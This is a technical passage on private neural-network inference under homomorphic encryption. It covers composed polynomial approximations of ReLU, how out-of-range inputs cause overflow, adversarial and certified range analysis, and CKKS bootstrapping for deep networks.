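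Li and colleagues also ran the last three tasks in CKKS, without bootstrapping. The encrypted network predicted the same class as its unencrypted polynomial version for every test input. The quadratic network ran with four levels, while the degree-7 version needed five. The quadratic network's activation step was 3.7 to 4.1 times faster, but the whole computation was only 1.18 to 1.68 times faster because the weighted sums took most of the time. For the aircraft and MASSIVE tasks, the client must compute the features itself to keep the original photograph or text private.

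The method does not extend directly to deeper networks. With a second activation layer, the score would contain products and powers of the coefficients, so finding them would no longer be a linear separation problem.

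## Close approximations of ReLU by composed polynomials

A polynomial that approximates ReLU closely enough can replace it in a trained network without retraining. Researchers usually build such a polynomial by composing smaller ones, as in the earlier chain of degrees 15, 15 and 27. These chains approximate the sign function, and one more multiplication then gives an approximation of ReLU.

### From the sign function to ReLU

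The sign function is 1 for positive inputs, −1 for negative inputs and 0 at zero. ReLU can be written as

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x\,(1 + \text{sign}(x))}{2}.$$

At $x = 3$ this gives 3 × 2 / 2 = 3, and at $x = -3$ it gives −3 × 0 / 2 = 0.

A server can approximate the sign by applying the same polynomial repeatedly. Cheon, Kim and Kim, in *Efficient Homomorphic Comparison Methods with Optimal Complexity*, describe a family of suitable polynomials. The simplest is

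$$f(x) = \frac{3x - x^3}{2}.$$

It leaves −1, 0 and 1 unchanged and moves everything in between away from zero, toward −1 or 1. The table applies it four times and puts the result into the formula for ReLU:

| Input | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | ReLU estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.869 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.4998 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.223 | 0.328 | 0.475 | 0.0737 | 0.0263 |
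| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |
| −0.5 | −0.688 | −0.869 | −0.975 | −0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The sign estimate is worst near zero, where the sign function jumps, because polynomials are continuous. At an input of 0.01, the estimate is 0.051 instead of 1. But the ReLU formula multiplies this error by $x/2$, so the ReLU estimate is off by less than 0.005 there. Its largest error, about 0.027, occurs near 0.12.

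Small inputs take many steps because $f$ multiplies them by only about 1.5 each time. An input of 0.01 needs ten steps to pass 0.5. Values near 1 converge much faster, and a single step takes 0.99 to 0.99985. Cheon and colleagues therefore start with steeper polynomials, such as one that multiplies small inputs by about 2.08. It also lowers 1 to 0.75, but later applications of $f$ bring that value back up. Starting with steeper polynomials cuts the number of steps for small inputs by nearly half.

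### Fitting each polynomial to the previous output

*Minimax Approximation of Sign Function by Composite Polynomial for Homomorphic Comparison* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a different polynomial for each step. The first is the minimax fit to the sign function, leaving out a small gap around zero. Each later polynomial is the minimax fit to the sign function on the range of values that the previous one produces. An algorithm picks the degrees. This method reduced the running time of encrypted comparisons by about 45% on average compared with the method of Cheon and colleagues.

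The sign function suits this approach because the target for positive inputs is always 1, whatever range the values have reached. The Remez algorithm can therefore fit the polynomial for each step separately. *Factorization-free Orthogonal Projection onto the Positive Semidefinite Cone with Composite Polynomial Filtering* (2025) proves that solving these fitting problems one after another gives the smallest worst-case error for the chosen degrees. According to the paper, no equally efficient method with such a guarantee is known for composing ReLU directly.

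Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, applied these compositions to neural networks. They measure precision by a number $\alpha$, which means that the error for ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ is at most $2^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 7$, they use two polynomials of degree 7, with coefficients rounded here:

$$p_1(x) = 7.30x - 34.68x^3 + 59.86x^5 - 31.88x^7,$$
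$$p_2(x) = 2.40x - 2.63x^3 + 1.55x^5 - 0.33x^7.$$

The first turns every input from 0.086 to 1 into a value between 0.606 and 1.394. The second brings all of those values to within about 0.014 of 1. The pair takes six levels, the same as three applications of $f$, but it separates small inputs from zero much faster:

| Input | $f$ applied three times | $p_2(p_1(x))$ | ReLU estimate from the pair | Error |
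|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.4984 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.328 | 1.011 | 0.1005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 0.101 | 0.497 | 0.0225 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.0059 | 0.0041 |

The error at 0.03 is close to the limit of $2^{-7}$, or 0.0078.

### More levels but fewer multiplications

Lee and colleagues also fitted single minimax polynomials to ReLU, up to degree 200, and extrapolated from the results. Precision $\alpha$ takes a degree of about

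$$2^{1.0013\alpha - 2.8483},$$

which agrees with the earlier error estimate of $0.14/n$. The table compares single polynomials with compositions. The degrees and multiplication counts come from the 2021 paper, with single degrees above 200 extrapolated. The levels for single polynomials follow from $\lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil$.

| $\alpha$ | Single degree | Levels | Ciphertext multiplications | Composed degrees | Levels | Ciphertext multiplications |
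|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 7, 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 7, 15 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 150 | 8 | 25 | 7, 7, 13 | 11 | 16 |
| 12 | 575 | 10 | 49 | 7, 15, 27 | 13 | 22 |
| 14 | 2,304 | 12 | 98 | 15, 27, 29 | 15 | 28 |

Composition can reduce the number of multiplications, but not the number of levels. At $\alpha = 14$, it needs 28 multiplications instead of 98, but 15 levels instead of 12 because its total degree is higher. The three composed polynomials have a total degree of 11,745, about five times the degree of a single polynomial with the same precision. Up to $\alpha = 8$, composition doesn't reduce the number of multiplications either.

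Single polynomials of high degree are also harder to compute accurately. Lee and colleagues stopped at degree 200 because, beyond that, the Remez algorithm needs very precise arithmetic to compute the coefficients and locate the points of largest error. *High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts* (2023) notes that such polynomials also need the Chebyshev form described earlier when evaluated in CKKS. Compositions can need this form too. For $\alpha = 9$, the first polynomial has degree only 15, but its largest coefficient in magnitude is about −56,553.

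Long compositions can also lose accuracy when the server runs out of levels partway through and has to bootstrap, which adds noise to values that have not yet settled near −1 or 1. The encrypted ResNet-20 of Lee and colleagues had 11 usable levels but needed 14 for each ReLU, so it bootstrapped once in the middle and once at the end. *A White-Box Bootstrapping Approach for High Precision Comparison Over Homomorphic Encryption* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) redesigned bootstrapping so that it reduces this noise. Its sign function reached about 40 bits of precision, compared with about 20 for earlier work with the same parameters.

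### Max pooling

The sign function also gives the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(a, b) = \frac{(a + b) + (a - b)\,\text{sign}(a - b)}{2}.$$

Lee and colleagues find the maximum of more than two numbers by comparing them in pairs, then repeating with the larger number from each pair until one remains. With 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the first round leaves 0.7 and 0.6, and the second leaves 0.7. A pool of $n$ values takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The inputs must stay slightly inside the approximation interval so that errors from one round do not push values out of range in the next.

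At $\alpha = 14$, each round takes 15 levels, so a 2-by-2 pool takes 30 levels (two rounds) and a 3-by-3 pool takes 60 (four rounds). VGG-19 has five 2-by-2 max pooling layers, which add 150 levels. *PrivSpike* (2025) uses mean pooling instead, which takes at most one level. But replacing max pooling with mean pooling in a trained network changes what the network computes and usually requires retraining.

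### Accuracy without retraining

Real networks produce values far outside $[-1, 1]$, so Lee and colleagues stretch the approximation to $[-B, B]$. This multiplies the error limit by $B$. They chose $B$ by adding a margin to the largest inputs that each kind of activation received, which gave $B = 50$ for CIFAR-10. The error limit is then about 0.05 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.003 at $\alpha = 14$.

They kept the trained weights and replaced every ReLU and max pooling step:

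| Network | Original | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 11$ | $\alpha = 12$ | $\alpha = 13$ | $\alpha = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 88.36% | 19.96% | 80.91% | 86.44% | 88.01% | 88.41% |
| ResNet-110 | 89.87% | 67.02% | 86.75% | 89.17% | 89.62% | 89.84% |
| VGG-16 | 91.99% | 32.93% | 78.27% | 89.69% | 91.13% | 91.87% |

The same networks scored about 10%, no better than guessing, when Lee and colleagues replaced ReLU with the square function or with Chou and colleagues' quadratic.

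For ImageNet they used $\alpha = 14$, with $B = 400$ for ReLU and $B = 100$ for max pooling:

| Network | Original | Polynomial version | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 77.52% | −0.79 |
| VGG-19 | 74.22% | 73.46% | −0.76 |
| Inception-v3 | 69.54% | 69.23% | −0.31 |
| GoogLeNet | 68.13% | 69.76% | +1.63 |

GoogLeNet's gain is odd because a close approximation should change few predictions. Lee and colleagues do not explain the gain, which may come from a difference in the test setup. The other three networks lose less than one percentage point.

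All these tests used unencrypted images. Lee and colleagues expected the same accuracy under encryption, but that depends on keeping the noise from CKKS and bootstrapping small.

They also proved that the difference between the two networks' outputs is at most $C \times 2^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ does not depend on $\alpha$. In the worst case, each approximated ReLU adds an error of at most $B \times 2^{-\alpha}$, and each weighted sum multiplies the existing error by up to the largest sum of absolute weights in any unit. If that sum is 5 in every layer, the error after a plain chain of 20 ReLUs can be about 24 trillion times as large as the first one. The theorem therefore shows that a high enough $\alpha$ always works, but the evidence that 14 is enough comes from the experiments.

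### Retraining or more levels

A short period of retraining makes a less precise approximation usable. Lee and colleagues trained the polynomial versions for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 were:

| $\alpha$ | Levels per ReLU | Without retraining | After ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 10.06% | 84.12% |
| 9 | 9 | 10.76% | 89.37% |
| 10 | 11 | 32.93% | 90.65% |
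| 14 | 15 | 91.87% | – |

Longer retraining can save more levels. The degree-18 polynomials of Baruch and colleagues take five levels each, and their ResNet-101 lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-152 lost 0.8 points with the composed approximation, but its 151 ReLUs would take 2,265 levels, compared with 755 using the degree-18 polynomials. Retraining happens once, while the server has to compute the extra levels on every query. An owner who has the training data and expects many queries therefore has good reason to retrain, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Composition is more useful when the training data is unavailable or when the network has to behave almost exactly like one that has already passed its tests.

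Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimized Layerwise Approximation for Efficient Private Inference on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that retraining with low-degree activations doesn't work well on large datasets. The ImageNet results of Baruch and colleagues weaken that argument, although their polynomials have degree 18, well above the 2 or 3 that Lee, Lee and colleagues have in mind.

The 2023 method speeds up inference without retraining by choosing a separate polynomial degree for each layer. It models each layer's inputs as normally distributed and fits the polynomial most closely where inputs are common. It then uses gradients to estimate how much an error in each layer would change the network's loss, and assigns higher degrees to the layers with the largest effect. Encrypted inference was 3.02 times faster for ResNet-20 and 2.82 times faster for ResNet-32 than with the same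 composition in every layer. In simulations, degree-3 polynomials were enough to replace GELU in a trained ConvNeXt.

The server can also compute ReLU during bootstrapping. CKKS bootstrapping already evaluates approximations of sine and its inverse. *RBOOT* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adapts these to produce $|x|$ as well as $x$, and half their sum is ReLU. This takes 8 levels per ReLU, compared with 14 to 20 for composed polynomials. Whole networks ran 2.77 times faster and used 81% less memory, with an accuracy loss below 0.1%. A follow-up, *BootNet* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), merges the convolution into the same step.

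### Choosing an interval for a fixed degree

When the number of levels limits the polynomial's degree, Woo and colleagues choose the interval $[-t, t]$ by weighing the polynomial's error inside it against the error from clipping inputs outside it. Increasing $t$ raises the first error and lowers the second. A minimax error oscillates between $E$ and $-E$ much like a cosine, so its mean square is about $E^2/2$.

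For the degree-15 fit to ReLU described earlier, this formula gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.077 on $[-2, 2]$, almost all from clipping, and about 0.035 on $[-5, 5]$, almost all from the polynomial's approximation error. The error is smallest on $[-3.2, 3.2]$.

Woo and colleagues approximate the clipping with scaled copies of

$$x - \frac{4}{27}x^3.$$

This turns 0.5 into 0.48, 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 0.19. Large inputs end up inside the interval, though sometimes with badly wrong values. Each copy takes two levels, and together the copies cover inputs up to 20 standard deviations from zero. An encrypted ResNet-20 test on CIFAR-10 has 1.88 billion activation inputs. Under a cautious model of rare large inputs, the expected number outside that range is below 0.001.

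With this approximate clipping, the best interval for ReLU widens to $[-4.6, 4.6]$ and the error is 0.039, compared with 0.128 for a degree-15 polynomial fitted on $[-20, 20]$. For GELU, the error falls from 0.125 to 0.012. These tests used simulated inputs and no neural network.

Woo and colleagues note that the comparison leaves out the levels needed for clipping. ReLU needs two clipping steps, which bring the total to eight levels. A single polynomial of degree 247 also fits in eight levels. By the earlier estimate of $0.14r/n$, its worst-case error on $[-20, 20]$ would be about 0.011 and its root-mean-square error about 0.008, both well below 0.039. But it needs about 30 ciphertext multiplications, while the clipped version needs roughly a dozen. For ReLU, clipping therefore saves multiplications but is less accurate at the same number of levels.

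## Inputs outside the range a polynomial was fitted on

Unless a network clips its activation inputs, each polynomial is reliable only while those inputs stay inside its approximation interval, and a single input that is slightly too large can ruin the network's output. The designer has to choose the interval before any encrypted data arrives, and the server cannot see whether a later input falls outside it.

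### One value through three layers

The pair of degree-7 polynomials from the previous section approximates ReLU on $[-1, 1]$. Stretched to $[-50, 50]$, it gives these results near the end of the interval and just beyond it:

| Input | After $p_1$ | After $p_2$ (estimated sign) | ReLU estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.39 | 1.01 | 45.2 |
| 52.5 | −0.94 | −0.99 | 0.1 |
| 55 | −3.85 | 2,962 | 81,482 |
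| 60 | −16.4 | 106 million | 3.2 billion |

An input 5% beyond the end of the fitted range comes out as almost 0 because its estimated sign has flipped, and an input 10% beyond it comes out more than a thousand times too large.

Suppose the next layer halves the 81,482 and adds only small terms from other units. The second activation then receives about 41,000, more than 800 times the limit of its interval. The highest-power term dominates at that size, and the two polynomials and the final multiplication by $x$ have a combined degree of 50, so the result has 157 digits. If the third layer halves that number and applies the same activation, the result has more than 7,000 digits.

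CKKS can hold encoded numbers only between $-Q/2$ and $Q/2$, where $Q$ is the current modulus. The value after the second activation takes more than 500 bits, which might still fit if the server has many levels left. The value after the third would take more than 20,000 bits, but the largest safe modulus for $N = 131{,}072$ has 3,523 bits, so the value would wrap around and become meaningless. Each rescaling also shrinks the modulus, so a value that fits at first can wrap around later.

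CKKS encodes all the slots of a ciphertext as one polynomial, and each coefficient depends on every slot. If a value in one slot makes the coefficients wrap around, it corrupts the other slots too, including any that hold other images from the same batch.

The server does not detect any of this, because the computation finishes normally and a corrupted ciphertext looks as random as a good one. The client might suspect a problem if the scores are in the thousands and it knows they usually lie between −15 and 20. A value like the 52.5 above gives no such sign, because it produces an activation of almost 0, which is ordinary.

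### How designers choose the range

Designers usually choose the range by running training data through the network and recording the smallest and largest input to each activation. Kern and colleagues note that designers often measure the original network because it is easier, although the polynomial version's values differ slightly. Some designers then double the sampled range, and others use one large fixed range for every layer. Both choices make the polynomial less accurate because it has to cover a wider range.

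Choosing the interval is harder for language models because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explains that these outliers widen the interval for all the slots, so every slot needs a higher-degree polynomial. One of the two ways the implementation reduces the outliers is by putting a fixed series of tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the user's query, which stabilizes the activations that follow. These tokens are public, so the server can process them in advance without encryption.

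It also multiplies the activations by a matrix that spreads large values over several coordinates. For example, such a matrix can turn (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50), which halves the largest value without losing information. Mathematicians also call this a rotation, but it is unrelated to the rotation of slots. Where algebraically possible, the designer can merge the matrix into the model's weights so that it adds no encrypted operations.

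### Min-max normalization

AboulAtta, Ossadnik and Ahmadi (2019), in *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, tried to make the inputs fit a chosen range instead of fitting the range to the inputs. Before each activation, their network computes

$$x' = r_{\min} + (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

Here $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values in the current batch of training images, and $[r_{\min}, r_{\max}]$ is the target range. The network trains with its original activation function, and a polynomial replaces that function afterward.

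During training, rescaling puts every value inside the target range. For encrypted images, the server rescales with moving averages of the minimum and maximum stored during training, as Garimella and colleagues later did. The rescaling can then be folded into the previous layer's weights, but values can fall outside the target range. For example, if three batches have maxima of 8, 10 and 12 and minima of −8, −10 and −12, the averages are 10 and −10. With a target range of $[-3, 3]$, an input of 12 becomes 3.6, which is outside the range.

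AboulAtta and colleagues also tried polynomials fitted on intervals narrower than the target range, which shows what out-of-range inputs do to accuracy. The table gives their results for SqueezeNet, an image network with 18 activation layers, on CIFAR-10. The target range was $[-3, 3]$, and the network scored 82.04% with ReLU:

| Degree | Fitted on $[-1, 1]$ | Fitted on $[-2, 2]$ | Fitted on $[-3, 3]$ |
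|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.12% | 75.75% | 71.36% |
| 4 | 10.08% | 64.65% | 80.29% |
| 6 | 10.09% | 18.94% | 81.46% |

At degree 2, the narrower interval $[-2, 2]$ works best because the fit is better near zero, where most inputs are. At degree 6, the same interval reduces accuracy to 18.94%, although about 97% of the inputs in one examined layer were inside it. Higher-degree polynomials are more accurate inside their interval but grow faster outside it. Even with only five hidden layers, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.33% to 6.10% when the interval of its degree-4 polynomial shrank from $[-3, 3]$ to $[-1, 1]$.

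These networks ran without encryption. The stored averages kept the inputs close enough to the target range for good accuracy, which they did not do in the experiments of Garimella and colleagues.

### Searching for inputs that overflow

In May 2026, Kern and colleagues measured how often inputs fall outside sampled ranges. They count an *overflow event* whenever any activation receives a value outside its range, even if the value does not later wrap around the modulus.

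In their simplest test, they set the ranges of a digit classifier with MNIST images, then ran it on unaltered images from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Overflows occurred for 5.18% of the USPS images. An honest client could therefore cause an overflow just by using digits from a different source.

They also wrote a program that searches for small changes to an image that would cause an overflow. It starts with an ordinary image and applies a slight rotation, a shift and some noise. It then runs the altered image through the network and computes

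$$\sum_{l} \max_j \left| z_j^{(l)} - \frac{a_j^{(l)} + b_j^{(l)}}{2} \right|,$$

where $z_j^{(l)}$ is the input to activation $j$ in layer $l$ and $[a_j^{(l)}, b_j^{(l)}]$ is its range. The sum is large when activation inputs are far from the middle of their ranges. The program uses gradients to find which changes to the rotation, shift and noise would increase the sum, makes those changes and repeats. Whenever a change exceeds its permitted limit, the program reduces it to that limit.

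The search uses the original network because gradients in the polynomial version are numerically unstable. The two networks have nearly the same activation inputs until one of those inputs leaves the range its polynomial was fitted on, so the original is a good substitute.

| Network | Tested on | Permitted changes | Overflow without changes | Overflow after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Unused half of the data | 15% of each feature's range | 0% | 0.05% |
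| Digits, four layers | USPS | 23° rotation, 20% shift, noise of 5/255 | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | CIFAR-10.1 | 17° rotation, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | CIFAR-10.1 | 17° rotation, noise of 15/255 | 0% | 46.70% |

CIFAR-10.1 is an independent test set for the CIFAR-10 categories. The noise limits are fractions of the full brightness range, so 15/255 is about 6%. Kern and colleagues do not explain why the larger CIFAR-10 network is so much more vulnerable than the smaller one, which has just over half as many activation units.

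None of the unaltered CIFAR-10.1 images caused an overflow, so the 46.7% does not estimate how often ordinary photographs fail. The search requires the network's weights and tunes the noise pixel by pixel, while random noise of the same strength would rarely push an activation so far. The USPS result is better evidence about accidental overflows, and the CIFAR-10 result shows that harmless-looking images can exceed ranges that seemed safe in testing.

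The rates may also be higher because each unit in these networks had its own range. Most encrypted networks use one range for a whole layer, which has to cover the most extreme unit and so leaves the others more room. Widening the ranges would presumably lower the rates too, but Kern and colleagues warn that overflow could still occur.

They reproduced the failures in real ciphertexts only for a subset of the digit images, where every overflow event caused arithmetic errors in the encrypted computation. They did not repeat this check for CIFAR-10, yet they conclude that the larger network's encrypted accuracy on the altered images must be below 53.3%. That conclusion holds only if every overflow event ruins the answer, and they acknowledge that a very small violation may still fit within the modulus.

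### Proving ranges instead of sampling them

A designer can rule out overflow by calculating the range of each activation's input over all permitted network inputs. This is easy in the first layer. If pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$, the result lies between −2.5 and 2.5.

Inputs to later layers are harder to bound because they depend on each other. Suppose two units both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that considers each unit's range separately gives $[-1, 1]$. Better methods track these dependencies, but they have to approximate nonlinear activations, and the overestimates build up from layer to layer.

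Manino, Magri and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, did this without analyzing high-degree polynomials. Their method, LiGAR, keeps each ReLU and adds an unknown error between $-\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_i$. Any limit that holds for this network also holds when a polynomial with an error of at most $\epsilon_i$ replaces each ReLU.

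LiGAR then chooses the errors so that the output stays within a given limit $\delta$ and the polynomial degrees are as low as possible. It estimates how strongly an error in unit $i$ can affect the output, as a factor $L_i$. Since ReLU's approximation error is roughly a constant $C_i$ divided by the degree, the problem is to minimize

$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{\epsilon_i} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i L_i\epsilon_i \le \delta.$$

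The solution makes $\epsilon_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{C_i/L_i}$, except for units that reach a preset cap on their error. For two units with equal $C_i$, factors $L_i$ of 1 and 100, and a limit of 0.011, the errors are 0.001 and 0.0001. The total degree is then 40% lower than if both units had the same error. LiGAR recalculates the ranges with the new errors and repeats the process, usually 20 to 30 times.

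Manino and colleagues tested it on a digit network with six hidden layers, using 1,000 training images and small regions around them instead of every possible image. With an output limit of 0.01, the largest error they observed on the test set was between 0.000006 and 0.0007, depending on the size of the regions. The guarantee therefore requires far more precision than typical images need, which they describe as a major obstacle to using such methods. They ran only the version with added errors because their software could not fit the polynomials reliably.

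*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) introduced ZonoPoly, which does compute the polynomials and proves tighter limits than LiGAR. Both methods support only ReLU, and neither came with a demonstration on encrypted data.

The 2026 method of Kern and colleagues also supports smooth activations such as GELU and produces a program that runs in CKKS. It goes through the network one layer at a time:

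1. Prove the smallest and largest value each unit can receive, for every permitted input.
2. Fit a separate polynomial to each unit's range with the Remez algorithm, and prove a limit $\epsilon$ on its error.
3. Treat the activation as the original function plus an unknown error between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and continue with the next layer.

The first layer's ranges hold for all permitted inputs. If every input to a layer is in range, every polynomial in that layer is accurate to within its $\epsilon$, so the next layer's ranges hold too. By induction, the ranges hold for every layer. Step 3 comes from LiGAR and allows an existing verification program, $\alpha$-CROWN, to carry out step 1.

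Proving $\epsilon$ for GELU takes an extra step because GELU is not made of polynomial pieces. The method first replaces GELU with six polynomial pieces and two straight lines that stay within $10^{-10}$ of it. It can then find the largest difference between the fitted polynomial and each piece by checking the ends of the piece and the points where the derivative of the difference is zero.

A second program bounds how far the final output can differ from the original network's. It tracks the difference layer by layer. Comparing only the two output ranges would be almost useless, since two outputs between −15 and 20 could differ by 35. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13, so if an activation's input is off by at most 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, its output is off by at most $1.13 \times 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0123$.

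For the four-layer digit network with ReLU, the new bounds on the output error are only about 1.2 times smaller than ZonoPoly's. Replacing ReLU with GELU lowers the bound almost 10,000-fold at degree 119.

### What the guarantee costs

The certified networks had no overflows in any test. Their accuracy matched that of the sampled-range networks on credit scoring and digits, and was 0.04 percentage points lower on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. On the larger one, it fell from 77.28% to 75.13% with polynomials of degree 247. The proven ranges are wider because they cover the worst possible input and include the verifier's overestimates, so a polynomial of the same degree fits less closely.

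GELU can make up for the wider proven ranges. At polynomial degrees of about 40 and above, the digit and aircraft networks had similar or smaller errors with GELU and proven ranges than with ReLU and sampled ranges. These errors were measured on the datasets and are not proven limits.

Ruling out overflow does not guarantee the right prediction. For the larger CIFAR-10 network at degree 247, the proven limit on the output error is 18.64. Two scores could move that far in opposite directions, so the top category is guaranteed to stay on top only if it leads by more than 37.28. The scores in the test data span only about 35, so no lead is that large. For the four-layer digit network with GELU, the limit is about 0.0003, so a lead of about 0.0006 is enough, ignoring the much smaller encryption error.

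The guarantee also assumes that the client sends permitted inputs. If the network takes pixels between 0 and 1 but the client encrypts values from 0 to 255, the proven ranges no longer apply, and the server cannot detect the mistake.

Kern and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the ranges narrow, so the owner of an existing model may have to retrain it. Their networks had up to 10,300 activation units but no more than six hidden layers. They expect much looser limits, and therefore lower accuracy, on the deeper networks common in image classification. To handle those networks, the method would also have to account for bootstrapping.

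## Bootstrapping and deep networks, from ResNet-20 to Llama 3.1 8B

ResNet-20 with a close approximation of ReLU needs 286 levels, far more than the 2024 security limits allow at any listed ring dimension. Large language models are even deeper. Such networks rely on bootstrapping to restore used-up levels. Bootstrapping is itself an encrypted computation that uses levels, takes time and adds error, so researchers try to do it as rarely as possible.

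### How CKKS gets its levels back

Gentry's original idea was to let the server run the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. Zama, a company that develops encryption software, writes in *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* that each run was estimated in 2009 to take up to 30 minutes.

CKKS follows the same idea. When a ciphertext has no levels left, its modulus is just the base prime $q_0$. Before reduction modulo $q_0$, decryption gives

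$$c_0 + c_1 s = m + q_0 I,$$

where $m$ is the message with its noise and $I$ is a polynomial with small integer coefficients. Reducing modulo $q_0$ removes $q_0 I$. Lee and colleagues, who built the first encrypted ResNet-20, have the server do this in four steps:

1. **Raise the modulus.** The server keeps the ciphertext's coefficients but treats them as numbers modulo a much larger $Q$. This restores the levels, but $q_0 I$ no longer disappears during decryption, so the ciphertext now contains $m + q_0 I$.
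2. **Move the coefficients into the slots.** The unwanted multiples of $q_0$ are in the polynomial's coefficients, while encrypted multiplication acts on slots. A set of weighted sums and rotations, similar to a Fourier transform, puts each coefficient in its own slot.
3. **Remove the multiples of $q_0$.** The server applies a polynomial that approximates reduction modulo $q_0$.
4. **Move the results back.** The reverse transform returns the cleaned values to the coefficients.

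The third step is the hardest because reduction modulo $q_0$ jumps at regular intervals, and polynomials cannot jump. A sine wave that repeats every $q_0$ is a good substitute near the multiples of $q_0$:

$$m + q_0 i \;\mapsto\; \frac{q_0}{2\pi}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi(m + q_0 i)}{q_0}\right) \approx m.$$

The integer $i$ has no effect on the sine, so it drops out. The table uses $q_0 = 1{,}000$ and $i = 4$. Its last column corrects the sine's curvature with a degree-5 Taylor polynomial for the inverse sine:

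| Message | Value after raising the modulus | Sine | Sine, then inverse sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,003 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 4,030 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 4,100 | 93.5 | 99.8 |
| 200 | 4,200 | 151.4 | 183.5 |

The message must therefore be small compared with $q_0$. This is one reason the unusually large activations in language models cause trouble. In a presentation on encrypted Llama models, Park, Park and colleagues list reduced bootstrapping precision among the effects of these activations.

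### What one bootstrapping takes

In the ResNet-20 of Lee and colleagues, $i$ can range from −16 to 16, so the sine has to cover about 32 full waves. A single polynomial would need a high degree to approximate that many. Lee and colleagues instead use a degree-54 polynomial to approximate a cosine at a quarter of the angle, which has only about eight waves. They then apply $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ twice to recover the full angle, and approximate the inverse sine with a degree-5 polynomial.

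By the usual count, the degree-54 polynomial takes six levels, the two doublings take two and the inverse sine takes three. The two transforms take two levels each, which brings the total to 15. The actual settings reserve 18, and multiplications by constants presumably account for the rest. The ciphertext has 29 levels in all, so 11 are left for the network:

| Part of the modulus | Size |
|---|---|
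| Base prime | 60 bits |
| 11 levels for the network | 11 × 50 = 550 bits |
| 18 levels for bootstrapping | 18 × 60 = 1,080 bits |
| Key-switching factor | 60 bits |
| **Total** | **1,750 bits** |

Bootstrapping takes up 1,080 bits, or 62% of the modulus. That alone exceeds the 868-bit limit for $N = 32{,}768$, so these settings need at least $N = 65{,}536$. A leveled network at that ring dimension can have about 36 levels of 45 bits. A designer whose network fits in those levels has little reason to use bootstrapping.

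The total of 1,750 bits is almost exactly the 2024 limit for $N = 65{,}536$, yet Lee and colleagues estimate only 98-bit security because their secret key has just 64 nonzero coefficients. A sparse key keeps the integers in $I$ small, so the polynomial has fewer waves to cover, but it also gives attackers less to guess.

Even with a sparse key, a coefficient of $I$ occasionally falls outside the range the polynomial covers. The polynomial then returns a useless value, which can ruin the prediction. Earlier bootstrapping methods had a failure probability of about $2^{-23}$ per coefficient. Processing one image in this network takes 1,149 bootstrappings with 2,048 coefficients each, or about 2.35 million coefficients in total, so about one image in four would fail at that rate. Lee and colleagues widened the range until the probability was below $2^{-40}$, which lowers the failure rate to about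 two images in a million. Unlike the overflows described earlier, these failures depend on the randomness of encryption and can happen with an ordinary image.

### Sending data back or looking up the answer

GAZELLE, a 2018 system by Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, avoids both bootstrapping and polynomial activations by involving the client. The server computes a layer's weighted sums under encryption, masks each result by adding a random number, and sends the masked results to the client, which decrypts them. The client and server then compute ReLU using a *garbled circuit*, a protocol that evaluates a function on two parties' secret inputs without revealing either. The result is masked again, and the client encrypts it for the next layer.

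GAZELLE computes ReLU exactly and starts each layer with fresh ciphertexts, so the network can have any depth. Its masks also hide the activation inputs, which the client could read in the 2007 protocol of Orlandi and colleagues. Lee and colleagues object that the client still has to take part in every layer, exchange a lot of data and know which activation function the model uses, but they borrowed GAZELLE's packing for their own convolutions.

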